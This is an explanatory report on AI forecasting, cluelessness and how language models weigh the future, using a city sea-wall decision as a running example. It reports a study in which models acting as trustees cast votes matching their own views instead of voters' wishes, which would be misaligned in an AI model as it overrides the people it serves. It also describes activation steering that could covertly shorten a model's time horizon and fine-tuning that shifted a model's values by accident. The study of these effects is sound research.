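AI models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the result in July 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes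 a 2025 projection that parity would come slightly later, in late 2026.

The change has been quick. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of four contests between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, although one of those leads could have been chance. As recently as spring 2026, superforecasters led the best AI entrant by 80.3 to 75.8 on ForecastBench's market questions, where a perfect score is 100 (Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*).

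Good Judgment disputes the July result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

More important for the sea wall, these scores are weak evidence of how well AI can forecast as far ahead as 2076. No current AI model is old enough to have been scored on even a ten-year forecast. Researchers can't test a model on Tetlock's questions from 1997 either, because its training data almost certainly includes what happened next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open question whether AI systems' accuracy extends to vaguer questions about the distant future.

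### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think better forecasting can't tell us whether an act will turn out best in the long run. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. Unknown to him, she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, nobody can tell whether sparing her was right, and the same is true of almost everything we do. A sea wall, for example, would change which children are born, and so all of the city's later history.

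Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks we can answer this worry when the unknown effects are evenly balanced. The wall might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving it unbuilt, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Those possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so the planner can base its decision on the effects it can foresee.

Greaves thinks a second kind of case is much harder, because we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them against each other. The wall might encourage more people to move into the lower city, making the disaster worse if a higher sea breaks through in 2126. It might also keep the city rich enough to protect itself better by then. These effects don't cancel out neatly, and two sensible planners could disagree about which is larger.

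This is a bigger problem for a patient planner. Suppose these later effects could be worth anything from a loss of 500 million to a gain of 500 million in 2126. With a γ of 0.97, preventing the storm damage of 2076 is worth 65 million, so building the 100 million wall loses 35 million. The effects in 2126 could change that by at most 24 million, so the planner still rejects the wall. With a γ of 0.999, preventing the storm damage is worth 185 million more than the wall costs, but the effects in 2126 could add or subtract about 450 million. The patient planner's decision therefore depends mostly on the effects in 2126, which are the least certain part of the estimate.

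One reply is that some long-term harms are foreseeable, especially losses that nobody can undo. A planner can expect that people in 2176 would rather have a piece of land than not, without knowing what they will want from it. Forecasts that radioactive waste will stay dangerous, or that an extinct species won't return, rest mainly on physics and biology, so they need less political foresight. Because these harms last, later events are also less likely to cancel them out.

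The reply doesn't cover every decision about the future. Building a wall might permanently destroy a salt marsh, and going without one might leave some of the 300 million of storm damage beyond repair, though the city could repair much of it. The reply supports reserving the land for a wall now more strongly than it supports starting construction.

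## The time horizons that language models apply

The designer of an AI planner like the one Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe chooses its discount factor, γ. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually has no such number. Unless somebody gives it a discount rate, its training determines how it weighs the present against the future, and researchers have to infer that weighting from its answers.

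### The same voter, thirty years on

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles that Burke distinguished. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models then decided how to vote on each person's behalf on 15 policies, each worded in two opposite ways. Ten of the policies, such as a higher minimum wage and more immigration, are contested. Experts largely agree on the other five, which cover carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

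As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores for each outcome with the formula

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for years 25 to 30. The vote went to the outcome with the higher total. Here α is a discount factor for five years instead of one, so a discount rate of 3% a year corresponds to an α of about 0.86, and an α of 1 counts all 30 years equally. In a simpler version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers took a weighted average. (In that version's formula a high α favours the short term. The results average both versions, so the researchers presumably reversed one scale first.)

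The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without a biography. On the contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's own view.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Trustee votes matching it, with the long term weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
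| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, average support for more immigration among the imaginary voters rose from 59% to 92%. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans changed most, with the share matching the models' own views on contested policies rising from 19% when the models acted as delegates to 62% when they acted as trustees. This share rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Votes cast on behalf of people earning under $50,000 also changed much more than those for people earning over $100,000.

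On the five policies where experts agree, the trustee's votes mostly moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Claude Sonnet's overall agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's agreement with them fell on average.

The trustees' shift towards the experts is less encouraging than it looks, because the models' own views already matched the experts' on almost every statement. A trustee that ignored the voters and followed its own views would have shifted the same way. To find out whether the trustees did this, researchers would need to test policies on which a model's views differ from the experts'.

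Greater weight on the future may not explain the changed votes, either. Fulay and colleagues give the example of Margaret, a conservative Republican in poor health, and a proposal for a government pension for everyone over 65. As a delegate, GPT-4o expected her to vote no because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored her outcome with the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. The pension scores higher however much weight the future gets. The model changed its vote because it was considering what would benefit Margaret instead of what she believes.

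Another voter, Maria, is a better example of a choice between the short term and the long term. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term. Without it, her scores were 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. Her vote switches to yes once the long term gets more than half the weight.

GPT-4o mini's trustee votes had a cruder problem. Under one wording of the question, the model voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, and under another, it voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak for the task. Officials who asked such an adviser only one version of a question would get a confident answer and no sign that a different wording could reverse it.

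The prompts asked about benefits to the voter, so these trustees served the voter's own later life, up to 30 years ahead, and not future generations. For the sea wall, such a trustee would count ten years of taxes and no flood protection, because its 30 years would end in 2056. Even with an α of 1, it would probably vote against the wall on behalf of almost every resident, unless it counted peace of mind or higher house prices as benefits.

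The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees chose what real people would later be glad of. The four models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the larger ones showed a wider gap between the two roles than the smaller ones, which is some reason to expect a gap in newer models too.

### What a later dollar is worth to a model

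Most other research on models' patience has them choose between sums of money. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) told 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They varied the larger sum, repeated each question 20 times, and estimated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some models, the rate also depended on the length of the wait.

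| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

An adviser that applied any of the 16 overall rates would reject the sea wall. The wall costs 100 million, and preventing 300 million of damage in 2076 is worth about 46 million today at 3.8% and about 1 million at 11.4%.

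The models might not apply these rates to a wall, though. Somebody who takes $100 now can invest it, so turning down $103 in a year makes sense if a savings account pays 4%. A model's choice to do this may reflect a reasonable estimate of interest rates, and the same model could still give suffering in 2076 as much weight as suffering today.

Doubt about whether later benefits will arrive also affects the models' answers, much as it affected those of the Americans whom Jacobs and Matthews asked about pensions. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons included the chance that the payer would default and the bother of tracking the money. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the measured discount rates apply in other settings.

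In a second part of the study, the researchers told the models that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1% to 20%. All 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time on average. A ministry that wants its adviser to discount at 3% can probably get this by telling it to, although the longest delay in the test was five years.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at the shape of the discounting. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months, and found the later sum at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve much better than a constant yearly rate. On a hyperbolic curve, money t years away has the weight

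1 ÷ (1 + kt)

where a higher k means more impatience. The weight falls quickly at first and then levels off. With a k of 0.05, money 50 years away keeps 29% of its value, compared with 9% at a constant 5% a year.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, as it does many people, and concluded that these models put considerable weight on the future. That conclusion is rather strong, given that the choices extended only five years ahead. Hyperbolic discounting also leads to the same kind of reversal as averaging residents' discount weights. With a k of 0.05, an adviser would recommend in 2026 that the city let its flood reserve grow until 2086, but in 2076 would recommend spending it at once.

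Newer models may have less of this problem. GPT-4o's implied rate in the table falls by half as the wait gets longer, which is what a hyperbolic curve predicts, but GPT-5's barely changes.

### Are models more patient than people?

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports that language models discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. The figure comes from a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum days or months later. People in an earlier study had a discount rate, k, of about 0.013 per day, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them. For Claude and Gemini, k was 0.0016, so the same $100 was worth about $95. The low end of the range, 3 times, comes from a small Qwen model that the researchers told to answer as a heroin patient.

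A model can be more patient than people on this questionnaire and still discount the future steeply. If a k of 0.0016 per day held for a whole year, the model would choose $100 today over anything less than $158 in a year. That is a far steeper discount than any treasury uses, or than Fish and colleagues found in the models they tested.

The researchers' second method gave nearly the opposite result. They tested two small Qwen models, raising the later sum until the model changed its answer. The smaller model was now more impatient than the people, with a median k of 0.018. When it wrote out its reasoning first, often no later sum up to 20 times the immediate one changed its answer. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In another case, its reasoning favored taking $14 today, but its final answer was to wait.

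*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which also offered models a choice between sooner and later sums, points to the same kind of instability. For most of the models, including several that reason before answering, a bigger reward or a shorter wait did not reliably make waiting more likely. Fish and colleagues found much steadier choices, perhaps because they asked models to decide on a user's behalf and explain the decision.

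Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested the common sense of 30 models by having them choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The small Qwen model that they studied most closely still chose the later money about half the time, mainly because it tended to pick whichever option was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time, though the Claude models seem to have used a rule of thumb that fails for longer deadlines.

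With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose $100,000 over $20,000 paid nine and a half years sooner. This isn't strong evidence of patience, since waiting earns a return of about 18% a year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later money 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. A cabinet that uses an adviser like that should ask about the wall at least twice, once with "build" listed first and once with "don't build" first.

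### Changing the horizon with a prompt

Telling a model how to think about the future might steady its patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then gave them a list of choices such as 20 cents in one week or 20 cents in four weeks. The point where a model switched to waiting implied a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so an instruction could change it by at most 0.33.

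Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to that maximum. Most of the others hardly responded, and GPT-4o became less patient when the researchers told it to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also became more patient when asked to play a finance minister and less patient when asked to imagine living through a disaster. The first result is mildly encouraging for a treasury, but the second is worrying for a cabinet that asks about flood defences in the week after a flood. Neither result should carry much weight, because the stakes were only 20 cents.

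These results differ from those of Fish and colleagues. A vague instruction affected few models, while a stated interest rate worked in nearly all of them. The two studies tested mostly different models, so the wording may not fully explain the difference, but officials would be wise to give an adviser a specific interest rate instead of a vague instruction.

Prompts are visible, but a model's time preference can also be changed internally. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They located the layers that matter most for choices about time and added a fixed pattern of numbers there, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern pushed answers towards the short term. In open-ended writing, the text shifted between dealing with emergencies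 and planning strategy. The quality of the writing fell when the change was too strong.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and they tested the method in only one model. If the method works in larger models, a supplier could shorten an adviser's time horizon without changing its instructions. Auditors could still catch the change by submitting the same wall proposal with different storm dates. The researchers would also like to use the method defensively, by monitoring a model's activations during important decisions and intervening if those activations drift.

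### From private money to future generations

In all these tests about money, the person who gives up a smaller sum today gets the larger one later. The sea wall is different because today's taxpayers pay for it and other people benefit. A model could therefore be very patient about a user's savings and still give little weight to people not yet born, just as a careful saver may oppose foreign aid.

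The evidence on GPT-4.1 suggests that a model's interest rate can be a poor guide to how much it favours future generations. Its implied interest rate of 4.1% made it the third most patient of the 16 models in *EconEvals*. Yet *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that, across 24 pairs of invented charities, GPT-4.1 had an average probability of only 16% of choosing the charity that safeguards future generations over the one that helps people alive today. On 16 open questions about moral priorities, 25% of its answers favoured the future. Uncertainty may explain part of this, since a charity that feeds hungry children now has more certain results.

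The study mainly tested how stories change a model. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories in which one character defends either future generations or people alive today. The two kinds of character otherwise differed only in their university, which appeared on items such as a sweatshirt or a cup. When the defenders of the future had ties to elite universities such as Yale, the share of the model's open answers that favoured the future rose to 55%. When the elite characters defended the present, it fell to 21%.

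In the comparison group's stories, the researchers assigned the universities at random, so prestige favoured neither side. The model's open answers hardly changed, but its probability of choosing the future-focused charity rose from 16% to 69%, which nobody had intended. A ministry that further trains an adviser on its own speeches and reports could also shift the adviser's concern for future generations by accident, and using only one kind of test might miss the change.

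Models' behaviour in groups is another reason for caution. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of language models harvesting apples from a shared supply that grows back. The models used up their supply within 250 steps, while the people kept theirs going for 1,000, even when the researchers made the apples grow back more slowly. An individual model's patience with a user's money may be a poor guide to how several models would manage a common fund.

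Tests with public budgets are closer to a cabinet's work. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide an imaginary social budget for Spain and for Germany among twelve areas of spending. Researchers could adapt this to the sea wall by varying the storm's date and, separately, whether today's taxpayers or people not yet born will benefit. If changing only the beneficiaries changed the answer, the model would be favouring people already alive rather than discounting. They would also need to hold wealth and certainty constant to avoid repeating the confusion in the money tests.

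### What a developer's rules would have to settle

Developers try to guide their models' behaviour with written rules. Fish and colleagues note that a February 2025 update to OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, emphasised "intellectual freedom" and "objectivity". Objectivity is a good rule for reporting how fast the sea is rising, but it is much harder to apply to the choice of δ, because every value of δ is morally contested.

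In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that developers offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Users would have to opt in, which is meant to keep the mode from becoming paternalistic. Its designers would have to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests the model should represent and what role it should play.

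The answer to the second question is fairly clear for a private user, and the result would resemble the trustee that Fulay and colleagues tested. The answer is not at all clear for a government, because the user is a minister or an official. A minister's long-term well-being may well include winning the next election, which is a reason not to build the wall. A rule for government advisers would have to say that the adviser serves citizens and specify whether they include the people who will live in the lower city in 2076.
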